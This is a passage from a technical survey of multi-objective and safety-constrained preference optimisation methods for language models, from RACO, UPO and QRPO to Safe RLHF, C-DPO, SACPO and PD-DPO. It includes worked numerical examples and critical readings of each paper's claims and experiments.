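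For example, in a model with two parameters, the gradients might be (1, 0) for the first objective and (−0.5, 0.5) for the second. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their weighted sum is (0.7, 0.1). The table shows how fast each loss falls for a small step against the chosen direction. A negative number means the loss rises.

| Direction | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (0.7, 0.1) | 0.70 | −0.30 |
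| Corrected, $c$ = 0.4: (0.5, 0.3) | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Corrected, $c$ = 0.7: (0.35, 0.45) | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The larger correction makes both losses fall, but it halves progress on the more important objective. Chen and colleagues found that the correction could shift too far towards an objective with a small weight, so they cap each objective's share of the correction at its weight. Because the method then rescales the correction to its original length, the cap has no effect when the whole correction comes from one objective, as it does here. In their experiments, the cap mattered most at unequal weights such as 0.8 and 0.2.

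Chen and colleagues prove that training converges to points that are stationary for the weighted loss and *Pareto-critical*, meaning that no small step would lower every loss at once. But every stationary point of a weighted sum of losses is already Pareto-critical, so the theorem does not guarantee a better trade-off than ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss. Any improvement must come from reaching a different stationary point or from stopping before convergence.

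The first test used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, with human labels for quality and automatic labels for conciseness that always favour the shorter summary. The two labels disagreed on 60 per cent of the pairs. On those pairs the gradients point in opposite directions, so any progress on both losses has to come from the remaining pairs. RACO improved the policy's ordering of held-out pairs on both objectives, while the weighted loss and another offline method, AMoPO, generally improved the more heavily weighted objective and worsened the other. RACO also had the best trade-offs between quality and faithfulness when judge models scored newly generated summaries, which matters because better ordering doesn't guarantee better writing.

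The safety results are more mixed. With GPT-5.1 as a judge that put harmlessness first, RACO lost more often than it won in six of 24 comparisons with the two baselines. The percentages are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests about 166 judgments per comparison and a standard error of about 4 points. With an error that large, several of the wins and all but one or two of the losses are too close to distinguish from a tie.

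Some developers discard the pairs on which objectives disagree. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested this on three models and three datasets, training with RACO's rule. At a fixed labelling budget, excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine settings. The drop was largest for two of the models on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and small elsewhere. When the paper's method was free to select any pair, 50 to 60 per cent of the pairs it chose on that dataset were conflicting. A policy can't agree with both objectives on such a pair, so it can always learn from at least one of the labels. The same reward models supplied the labels and measured the rewards, but GPT-4o's judgments broadly favoured the full method over other ways of selecting pairs.

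### Thresholds and a moving set of weights

Weights are hard to choose in advance because a weight of 0.2 on harmlessness doesn't specify how harmless the policy will be. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) replaces the weights with minimum thresholds. Its algorithm, MOPO, maximises one primary objective while keeping the others above their thresholds, which can be adjusted. In the three-policy example, requiring a harmlessness of at least 5 selects the middle policy, which no choice of weights would select. A threshold has no effect if it is too low, and no policy can meet it if it is too high.

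Another approach trains a single model to handle any weighting of the objectives, which the user chooses in the prompt. MAESTRO, the method in *Which Preferences to Train On* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), uses prompts such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and trains the model to maximise the matching weighted reward. It uses PPO with reward models and newly sampled responses, so unlike DPO, it does not train offline.

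It is hard to decide which weights to train on. Lee and colleagues first drew them from fixed distributions. Concentrating on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it collapsed the front for humour and helpfulness, and sampling near the extremes restored it. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training. An adversary repeatedly shifts it towards weights at which the current policy scores badly, and the policy then trains on weights drawn from it. The distribution always keeps some spread so that training doesn't jump from one worst case to the next.

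On a 7-billion-parameter model, MAESTRO covered the largest area of trade-offs on all three pairs of objectives that Lee and colleagues measured. One run took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for eleven separate RLHF runs at different weights. MAESTRO also stayed ahead when reward models not used in training rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness answers, so the gain does not come only from exploiting particular scorers. However, the adversary selects weights where the policy scores low, not where it falls furthest short of the best achievable score, so training can focus on weights at which no policy could do much better.

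## Can goals without preference labels be optimised this way?

A margin adds a second score to a pair that annotators have already labelled. Many scores don't require a pair, because a toxicity classifier or a reading-level formula can rate a single response. Badrinath and colleagues designed Unified Preference Optimization (UPO) for such scores. UPO keeps an ordinary preference loss for the annotators' choices and adds a separate term that applies the auxiliary objective to each response individually.

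### From a score to a weighted likelihood

Let $R(x,y)$ be the auxiliary score of a response. Raw scores are hard to compare across prompts, since a request for insults draws more toxic answers than a question about gardening. UPO therefore subtracts a learned baseline $V(x)$, which predicts the score that responses to this prompt usually get. A small network on top of the language model learns the baseline from the scored dataset. The difference,

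$$A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x),$$

is the *advantage*. It is positive for a response that scores better than usual for its prompt.

Suppose the auxiliary score were the only goal. Putting $\alpha A$ in place of the reward in the RLHF objective gives the familiar solution:

$$\pi_r^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_r(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\alpha A(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The baseline has no effect on this policy, because it is the same for every response to a prompt. To pull the trained policy towards $\pi_r^*$, UPO minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over the responses of $\pi_r^*$ and not over the policy's own. Without the parts that don't depend on the policy, that means minimising

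$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r^*}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = -\frac{1}{Z_r(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\alpha A(x,y)/\beta}\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Badrinath and colleagues then drop $Z_r(x)$, use the dataset's responses in place of samples from the reference model, and add the result to the preference loss with a weight $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[e^{\alpha A(x,y)/\beta}\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

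The new term is an *advantage-weighted likelihood*, which amounts to supervised training that gives better responses more weight. It needs no new samples, and in the paper's tests it added at most 0.4 per cent to the training time.

Dropping $Z_r(x)$ changes how much each prompt counts, because $Z_r(x)$ differs between prompts. The baseline partly corrects for this. The other shortcut assumes that the dataset's responses are distributed like the reference model's, but the experiments used responses from three existing public datasets.

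### Training still imitates poor responses

If $\alpha/\beta$ is 1, a response with an advantage of +0.3 gets a weight of 1.35 and one with −0.3 gets 0.74. Both weights are positive, so the term raises the probability of the poor response too, but less strongly. Only the preference loss directly lowers the probability of any response. If a prompt has just one response in the dataset, the term on its own would train the policy to give that response every time, however low its score.

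The number that multiplies the advantage affects how selective the weights are. Badrinath and colleagues give $\alpha/\beta$ as 5 in one appendix, but the code in another appendix multiplies the advantage by a temperature, which they set to 0.5. The last column of the table gives the probability that the term alone would assign to the better of two responses, assuming that they appear equally often in the dataset and have advantages of +0.3 and −0.3.

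| Multiplier | Weight at +0.3 | Weight at −0.3 | Probability of the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 57% |
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 65% |
| 5 | 4.48 | 0.22 | 95% |

At 5, the term filters out most poor responses. At 0.5, it is close to ordinary supervised training on everything in the dataset.

### Does the sum have the right optimum?

An appendix to the paper gives a proof that the summed loss has the same optimum as the combined objective, which is the annotators' reward plus $\alpha A$, minus the KL penalty. The proof makes two assumptions that don't match the method. It uses reverse KL for the auxiliary term, although training uses forward KL. It also treats the preference loss as maximising expected reward alone, which would put all probability on the single best response. DPO's loss already contains the reference model and beta, so its optimum is much less concentrated.

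A small example shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, and set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1. The annotators' reward and the auxiliary score are each higher for response A by 1. The combined objective adds them, so A leads by 2 and the optimal policy gives A 88 per cent of the time. But the DPO loss and the auxiliary term are each lowest when the policy gives A 73 per cent of the time, so their sum is lowest there too, whatever the value of $\gamma$. Minimising the sum of the losses produces a compromise between the policies that minimise each one, which here are the same.

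The main experiments use KTO, the method for single responses marked good or bad, as the preference loss. To include KTO in the proof, Badrinath and colleagues replace its average value with an average of log odds, arguing that log odds increase with the value. However, the two averages can rank sets of values differently. The values 0.6 and 0.6 have a higher average than 0.99 and 0.15, but a lower average log odds. Since the proof doesn't justify this replacement, UPO is best judged on its experimental results.

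### What the 60 per cent improvement measures

Badrinath and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion. They chose these models partly because developers had already made newer ones safer, leaving less to improve. The work appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, but the experiments date from 2024 and used models that were already old.

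The auxiliary score combined safety, with a weight of 0.95, and reading level, with a weight of 0.05. The safety score was one minus the highest of six probabilities from a toxicity classifier, covering categories such as insults and threats. The reading-level score was highest for text at or below US fourth-grade level and zero for text at or above ninth-grade level. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each policy's answers with the responses annotators had preferred, considering helpfulness, safety and conciseness.

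The table gives averages over the five models. A violation is a safety category in which the classifier rated the policy's answer less safe than the preferred response by more than 0.001 in probability.

| Method | Judged win rate (%) | Violations on the 10% most unsafe prompts (%) | Average reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.4 | 36.2 | 7.6 |
| KTO | 20.2 | 45.7 | 9.1 |
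| DPO | 22.4 | 50.2 | 8.7 |
| MODPO | 22.1 | 46.8 | 8.7 |
| Offline PPO | 31.7 | 36.6 | 8.1 |
| Offline PPO with the auxiliary score | 29.4 | 37.1 | 8.3 |
| UPO | 32.3 | 28.2 | 7.5 |

The paper's reported 60 per cent improvement over KTO in judged quality mostly reflects how badly KTO did on the small, old Pythia models. The improvement is relative, from 20.2 to 32.3. On the Pythia models KTO averaged 7.4 per cent and UPO 24.1, while on the Llama models the averages were 39.7 and 44.6. KTO's answers on Pythia-6.9B were typically more than five times as long as the preferred responses, and the judge was told to penalise unnecessary length. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, saw a milder version of the same failure, with KTO's answers on Pythia-6.9B doubling in length during training. UPO gained 2.9 points over plain supervised fine-tuning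 and 0.6 over offline PPO, which didn't use the auxiliary score. The 0.6-point gain is well within the margin of error.

The ranking also depends on the judge's instructions. On Llama-13B, a version of UPO built on DPO scored 45.1 per cent to DPO's 36.1. Under AlpacaEval's instructions, DPO led by 58.1 to 48.9. Across the models that Badrinath and colleagues tested this way, AlpacaEval win rates correlated at 0.90 with answer length.

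### How much did the auxiliary score contribute?

In one run on Llama-13B, Badrinath and colleagues replaced the auxiliary score with random numbers. The judged win rate was 47.4 per cent, slightly above the 44.4 per cent with the real score. They present this as evidence that noisy scores do no harm, and explain that random weights make the term roughly equivalent to ordinary supervised training. The result also suggests that UPO's advantage over KTO in judged quality comes from the supervised training rather than the score.

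The reading-level results support the same conclusion. With a weight of 0.05, the easiest and hardest answers differ by at most 0.05 in the combined score, so even with a multiplier of 5, the easiest count only 28 per cent more than the hardest. UPO's average grade of 7.5 is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning's. When reading level was the only auxiliary objective, the average grade on Llama-13B fell to 7.0, compared with 7.3 at the default weight, 7.6 for supervised fine-tuning and 9.5 for KTO. The reading-level score may have had some effect, but supervised fine-tuning achieved most of the improvement over KTO without it.

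The safety result is stronger, because UPO had 8 points fewer violations than supervised fine-tuning, and imitating the same kind of data doesn't obviously explain that. On Llama-7B, UPO also did clearly better than DPO and offline PPO when Badrinath and colleagues counted only differences in probability above 0.1. However, the same classifier supplied the training score and measured safety. The percentages for the most unsafe prompts are consistent with a sample of 63 prompts per model, and the stated margins of error appear to treat the six categories for each answer as independent. Over all prompts, violations fell only from 2.7 to 2.2 per cent. The comparison also lacks a control, because Badrinath and colleagues reported the random-score model's judged win rate but not its toxicity.

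### Scores that can push a response down

A loss can use single scores without imitating poor responses if the weights may be negative. Guo and colleagues found such weights inside DPO itself. They rewrite its loss, averaged over all possible labels, as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(y)\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] + \text{regulariser},$$

where $s(y)$ is a response's average chance of beating another one, minus a half. A response that usually loses has a negative $s$, so training lowers its probability. The regulariser is the DPO loss for annotators who are evenly split on every pair, and it is lowest when the policy equals the reference model. Only the first term depends on the labels. A developer can therefore replace $s$ with a good-or-bad mark or a numerical score, provided that its average is subtracted first.

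Negative weights are risky without a good regulariser, because a log-probability can fall without limit. Standard DPO computes the regulariser only on labelled pairs, so it limits the gap between two responses, but both can still lose probability. Guo and colleagues' method, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), adds an item to the comparison that stands for all responses outside the dataset. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses.

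A typical labelled response has a probability of around $e^{-50}$, so this extra item keeps nearly all the probability, and its log ratio to the reference model stays close to zero. Comparing a labelled response with this item therefore keeps the response's probability near its reference value. The regulariser must also be strong enough, since below some threshold the loss may have no minimum.

PRO's results depend heavily on the strength of its regulariser. Guo and colleagues discarded 99 per cent of the good examples from a dialogue dataset and trained Pythia-6.9B on the rest. With a regulariser strength of 2.5, PRO's answers beat the dataset's preferred responses only 5.6 per cent of the time. At 17.5, they won 57.2 per cent of the time, more than the 53.4 per cent reached with all the data. KTO's answers won 22.6 per cent of the time on the reduced data, and raising its beta didn't help.

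On Mistral-7B, a newer model, PRO trained on responses marked good or bad had a length-controlled win rate of 20.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, against 18.4 for DPO and 17.4 for KTO, each at its best beta. When trained on numerical ratings of four responses per prompt, PRO did better on three of four benchmarks than a method designed for ratings. Those ratings measured general quality, so the results show that PRO can learn from a score, but they don't show how well it would reduce toxicity or lower the reading level.

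### An exact target for each response

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates how probable each response should become. This requires $Z(x)$, a sum over all responses, which cancels in DPO only because DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. Estimating $Z(x)$ from samples is generally impractical. The paper calculates that if scores follow a standard normal distribution and beta is 0.1, a usable estimate needs about $10^{40}$ samples, because a few very rare, very high scores dominate the sum.

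Their method, QRPO, replaces each score with its rank. Let $q$ be the share of the reference model's own responses that score no higher than the given one. For responses from the reference model, $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores looked like, so the sum has an exact value:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

Training then minimises the squared difference between $\beta\rho$ and $q-\beta\log Z$, where $\rho$ is the log of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. When $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77. A response that scores higher than 77 per cent of the reference model's responses should therefore keep its probability, the best should become ten times as likely, and the median response should become about a fifteenth as likely. UPO's likelihood term would still raise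 the probability of that median response.

Ranks don't show how much better one response is than another, however. A response at the 99.9th percentile has almost the same target as one at the 99th, even if it is far better. QRPO also needs a batch of the reference model's responses to every prompt, generated and scored before training. Matrenok and colleagues found that larger batches improved the results.

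Matrenok and colleagues tested QRPO on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using LeetCode programming problems and scoring each solution by the share of test cases it passed. The starting model averaged 20.9 per cent. QRPO raised this to 32.7, DPO to 30.2 and SimPO to 22.3. Supervised training on correct solutions alone, which is weighted likelihood with weights of 1 and 0, lowered it to 18.8. QRPO's lead over DPO is small, but the drop under supervised training suggests that methods that rely on imitation can make a model worse even when the score picks out the right responses.

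### Unlearning: only negative examples

Sometimes a developer has examples of what a model should stop producing but none of what it should say instead, such as when someone wants private details removed. The obvious approach, called gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to lower the probability of each unwanted text. But it keeps lowering the probability just as strongly after the text has become very unlikely, and the model soon produces gibberish.

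Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, start from DPO and delete the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\rho)\big].$$

Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta\rho)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this weight starts at 1 and falls to 0.54 when the text's log-probability has dropped by 10, and to 0.013 when it has dropped by 50. The updates therefore shrink as training makes the text less likely. In the simplified setting of logistic regression, the model's distance from its starting point provably grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, while under gradient ascent it grows in proportion to the number of steps. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and the two methods coincide.

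Negative preference optimisation was tested on TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Llama-2-7B was trained on all the authors and then made to forget some of them. A statistical test compared the result with a model that had never been trained on those authors. A p-value above 0.05 counted as success, which is a lenient standard because a test can miss a real difference. When 10 per cent of the authors had to be forgotten, only negative preference optimisation combined with supervised training on the remaining data passed while preserving most of the model's other abilities. With a larger weight on the supervised term, the combination also passed when 50 and 90 per cent of the authors had to be forgotten.

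The loss lowers the probability of particular texts but doesn't specify what should replace them. The trained model usually answered questions about an author it had been trained to forget fluently, but with the wrong facts. That may be acceptable for private data, but it is a poor result for a user who wants a true answer or an admission of ignorance. Zhang and colleagues left adversarial prompts to future work, so their experiments don't show whether a determined user could still recover the information.

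### Responses that the dataset doesn't contain

All of these methods can train on a fixed set of responses, but then a score can only rank the responses in that set. For example, if every answer to a prompt about tax law is written at the tenth-grade level or above, UPO's reading-level score is zero for all of them. The answers then get equal weights, and the term trains the policy to imitate difficult prose. A simpler answer may still become more likely if the network generalises from other prompts, but the loss for this prompt does not favour it.

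*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents a general theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods that compare responses, such as DPO and IPO, are guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only with *global coverage*. This means that every response a policy might produce has a reasonable chance of appearing in the dataset. Online reinforcement learning needs such coverage only for policies near the reference model, because it can try new responses and score them. One hybrid keeps DPO's loss on the fixed pairs but estimates the KL penalty from the policy's own samples. The penalty restrains the policy on responses missing from the dataset, but it doesn't show which of them are good.

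Fixed data can also carry over the faults of the model that generated it, as *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) points out. That paper studies training in rounds, where each new policy generates the responses for the next round, so coverage changes as the policy improves.

Training in rounds helps both by supplying new responses and by using a separate preference model between rounds. In experiments by Zhang, Zhou and Cai on small Pythia models, that model judged newly generated responses more accurately than the policy's implicit rewards did, even though both started from the same checkpoint. Their offline method, DP3O, performed about as well as iterative DPO in 42 per cent less time. For an auxiliary objective such as reading level, the developer already has a separate scorer, so offline training mainly lacks new responses.

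The obstacle is the computing time needed to generate new responses. Badrinath and colleagues estimated that training Llama-13B on its own samples would take about 26 days on eight A100 processors, compared with roughly a day offline, though they acknowledged that optimisations could reduce this. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a compromise that needs less computation: the policy generates one batch of responses before training, and the developer mixes them with existing data. If the goal is to match human preferences, someone must then label the new batch. For an auxiliary objective, a classifier or formula can score it automatically, so the developer has less reason to rely on old responses alone.

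## How is an average limit on harm enforced?

A limit on harm, unlike a margin or an extra loss term, belongs in the optimisation problem itself. Let $c(x,y)$ be a response's cost, a score for its harmfulness, and $b$ the highest acceptable average. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le b.$$

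The expected cost averages over prompts and over the policy's own responses. This makes the limit an average constraint, which single responses may exceed.

### Putting a price on cost

The standard solution charges the policy for its cost. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ sets the price, and the policy maximises the *Lagrangian*

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-b\big).$$

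At a fixed price this is the RLHF objective with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward, so the best policy has the familiar form

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}.$$

The remaining step is to find the right penalty weight on harm. Suppose beta is 1, the limit on average harm is 0.2, and a single prompt has three possible responses. Their reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their harm scores are 0, 0.2 and 1.

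| Multiplier | Response probabilities | Expected reward | Expected cost | Dual function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.587 | 1.027 |
| 2 | 0.401, 0.438, 0.160 | 0.759 | 0.248 | 0.620 |
| 2.5 | 0.448, 0.443, 0.109 | 0.661 | 0.197 | 0.610 |
| 4 | 0.560, 0.410, 0.030 | 0.471 | 0.112 | 0.687 |

The reference model has an expected harm of 0.26, which is already over the limit. Training without a penalty on harm more than doubles this figure, because the most harmful response also has the highest reward.

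The last column gives the *dual function*, the highest value the Lagrangian can reach at each price:

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\Big]+\lambda b.$$

The net penalty is never positive for a policy that meets the limit, so $D(\lambda)$ is at least as high as the objective of any such policy. The minimum of $D$ equals the best objective achievable within the limit, provided that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit (*Slater's condition*). The condition holds here because always giving the first response has a cost of zero. The minimum is at a multiplier of about 2.47, where the expected cost is exactly 0.2.

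The slope of $D$ is the limit minus the expected cost, so each update raises the multiplier in proportion to any excess cost, lowers it when the cost is under the limit, and never takes it below zero. Starting from 0 with a step size of 5, the multiplier moves to 1.94, 2.22 and 2.34 as it approaches 2.47.

At the optimum, the policy still gives the most harmful response 11 per cent of the time. That response's harm score is five times the limit, but the average stays within the limit because 45 per cent of responses score zero. Low scores on some prompts can also offset high scores on others, so a policy may meet the limit and still be reliably harmful on a rare topic.

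### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. Annotators compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also marked each response as safe or unsafe. Separating the questions raised agreement between annotators from 61.7 per cent for a single overall preference to 69.0 per cent on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety.

The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model. The cost model needs the safety marks as well as the harmlessness comparisons, because comparisons alone can't set the zero point that an absolute limit requires. Dai and colleagues imagine a response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, give it a cost of zero, and treat each safety mark as a comparison with that response. Unsafe responses should then have positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

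The goal is for every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so the average cost is limited instead, with an adjustable offset to make the limit stricter. Because costs can be negative, an average limit still allows some responses with costs above zero. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9.

Training alternates between updating the policy with PPO, using the reward minus the multiplier times the cost, and updating the multiplier from a moving average of the cost. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds on Alpaca-7B, collecting new responses and labels each time. From the second round they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that human annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent. Human judges also rated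 the final model as much more helpful than the original. The drop in harm reflects the three rounds of new data as well as the constraint.

A more direct test of the multiplier compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on harm. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the middle weights of 1 and 2 gave a worse balance than Safe RLHF. In theory, the right fixed weight would give the same policy as the constrained problem, because the KL penalty leaves only one best policy for each weight. The multiplier's practical advantage is that the weight is found during training.

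### C-DPO removes the reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy, and using PPO adds to the computation. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) replaces PPO with DPO in a method called C-DPO. DPO needs labels that reflect reward minus weighted cost, but the annotators judged reward and cost separately.

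C-DPO therefore creates the labels. Trained models score the reward $r$ and cost $c$ of both responses in every pair. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference in $r-\lambda c$ between the two responses into a probability, which C-DPO uses to sample a new label. It then runs DPO on the relabelled pairs, estimates the new policy's average cost, adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$, relabels the pairs and repeats. Liu and colleagues prove that each DPO run finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$ if the relabelled dataset is large enough to recover $r-\lambda c$ exactly. The proof applies to cost as scored by the cost model and doesn't bound the error when data is limited.

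The test of C-DPO used Llama-2-7B with a limit of zero on average harm, and scored five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. Beaver-v1 is the model from the first round of Safe RLHF.

| Model | Reward (mean ± spread) | Cost (mean ± spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
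| C-DPO, multiplier 1 | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| C-DPO, multiplier 0.4 | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

With a multiplier of 0.4, C-DPO meets the limit and keeps much of DPO's reward. But if the spread is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly normally distributed, about 49 per cent of its responses have a cost above zero, which classes them as unsafe. The comparison with Safe RLHF is only rough, because Beaver-v1 started from an older model, Alpaca-7B, and has a cost far below the limit.

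### SACPO removes the reward and cost models

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid relabelling by splitting the exponential in the optimal policy into two factors:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{helpful policy}}\;\times\;e^{-\lambda^* c(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Up to rescaling, the first factor is the policy that ordinary DPO learns from helpfulness labels. The second factor has the same form as another round of DPO. SACPO therefore first trains a helpful policy $\pi_r$, then uses it as the reference model for DPO on safety labels, with $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

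In the three-response example, the first stage gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. With a multiplier of 2.47, the second stage multiplies them by 1, 0.61 and 0.085. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.445, 0.443 and 0.111, which is the constrained optimum.

SACPO trains only two policies and needs no scoring models. The helpfulness and safety datasets don't have to share prompts, and either stage can use KTO if its labels rate responses individually rather than in pairs. The order of the stages makes no difference in theory. But the factorisation depends on reverse KL, so it doesn't extend to the other divergences in f-DPO.

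SACPO has no procedure for finding the multiplier. Wachi and colleagues prove that the optimal multiplier is at most the objective lost by switching from the best policy to a safe one, divided by the safe policy's margin below the limit. In the example, taking the policy that always gives the first response as the safe one gives an upper bound of 6.5, far above the true value of 2.47. They also bound the loss in reward and the violation of the limit. However, Wei, Guo and colleagues point out in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* that these bounds depend on the difference between the chosen and the optimal multiplier, which can be arbitrarily large.

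Wachi and colleagues report that SACPO made Alpaca-7B more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF did. They also merge the helpful policy with the final one, which lets a developer adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness after training.

### MoCAN and PeCAN find the multiplier before training

The dual function depends only on the reference model's responses and their scores. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this to find the multiplier before training the policy. Its first method, MoCAN, generates responses from the reference model, scores them with existing reward and safety models, and finds the multiplier that minimises $D$. This search takes little compute because $D$ is convex and has one variable per constraint. MoCAN then relabels pairs as C-DPO does and runs DPO, each only once.

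The limit requires the policy to be safer on average than the reference model by a chosen amount. In the three-response example, a limit of 0.2 means an improvement of 0.06 on the reference model's 0.26. Any constant added to all the safety scores for one prompt cancels from this difference, so the scores don't need a fixed zero point.

The second method, PeCAN, runs DPO once on helpfulness labels and once on safety labels. It then uses the two policies' implicit rewards as scores, in place of reward and safety models. It finds the multiplier from these scores and trains a third policy.

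Both methods must estimate the sum inside $D$ from samples. A few high-scoring responses can dominate the estimate, as with the $Z(x)$ that QRPO avoids estimating. Huang and colleagues found that the multiplier stabilised with about 600 prompts, but was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially when the required improvement was large. A multiplier that is too high makes the policy safer than required and less helpful.

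Huang and colleagues tested the predictions on Alpaca-7B, using 1,000 prompts and 128 responses to each. They set eight targets, ranging from a safety score 1.4 points below the reference model's to one 5.4 points above it, and the trained policies nearly met them. The results show that the optimisation worked, but not that the safety model was accurate, because the same safety model scored the responses before and after training. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, MoCAN had the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety of the methods compared. PeCAN did slightly worse, mainly because its policies' implicit rewards reflected the preferences imperfectly.

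The guarantee bounds the shortfall in true reward and in true safety, each by an amount proportional to the error in the corresponding model. But it assumes that the truly optimal policy also meets the limit according to the learned safety model. Wei and colleagues object that a developer can't easily verify this. The assumption is also fragile. If the limit affects the solution, the optimal policy lies exactly on the limit, so any underestimate of that policy's safety improvement breaks the assumption.

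### PD-DPO updates the multiplier from safety marks

Wei and colleagues aim to learn the multiplier without a cost model. Their method, PD-DPO, begins like SACPO by training a helpful policy $\pi_r$ with DPO. They then solve the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ for the cost and substitute it into the Bradley–Terry model of the cost labels. Let $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta$ be the log-ratio gaps of the helpful policy and the new policy, both measured in favour of the more harmful response in a pair. The loss is

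$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PD-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\big(\Delta_r-\Delta\big)\right)\right].$$

Wei and colleagues present this as a new objective that differs from SACPO's. At a fixed multiplier, though, the two losses are identical. The original reference model's probabilities cancel from $\Delta_r-\Delta$, which leaves

$$\Delta_r-\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y^s\mid x)}{\pi_r(y^s\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^h\mid x)}{\pi_r(y^h\mid x)},$$

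where $y^s$ is the safer response and $y^h$ the more harmful one. This is DPO on safety labels with $\pi_r$ as the reference model and $\beta/\lambda$ as beta, exactly as in SACPO's second stage.

PD-DPO's main addition is how it updates the multiplier. It assumes that annotators mark a response with cost $c$ as unsafe with probability $\sigma(c)$, so repeated marks on the same response can be used to estimate its cost. The method collects marks on the reference model's responses, weights each response by how much more likely the new policy is to give it than the reference model is, and averages the weighted costs. It then adjusts the multiplier and trains the policy again.

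With high probability, the amount by which true cost exceeds the limit and the loss in the objective both shrink as the method gets more rounds, marks and comparisons, provided that the data cover the relevant responses well. Besides Slater's condition, this guarantee requires both kinds of preference to follow the Bradley–Terry model. The analysis also treats every pair of prompt and response as a separate quantity to learn, and the error grows with the square root of the number of such pairs. A language model has far too many possible responses for the bound to be useful in practice. A variant that collects new comparisons removes the dependence on coverage, but Wei and colleagues tested it only in a simulation with 30 prompts and ten responses.

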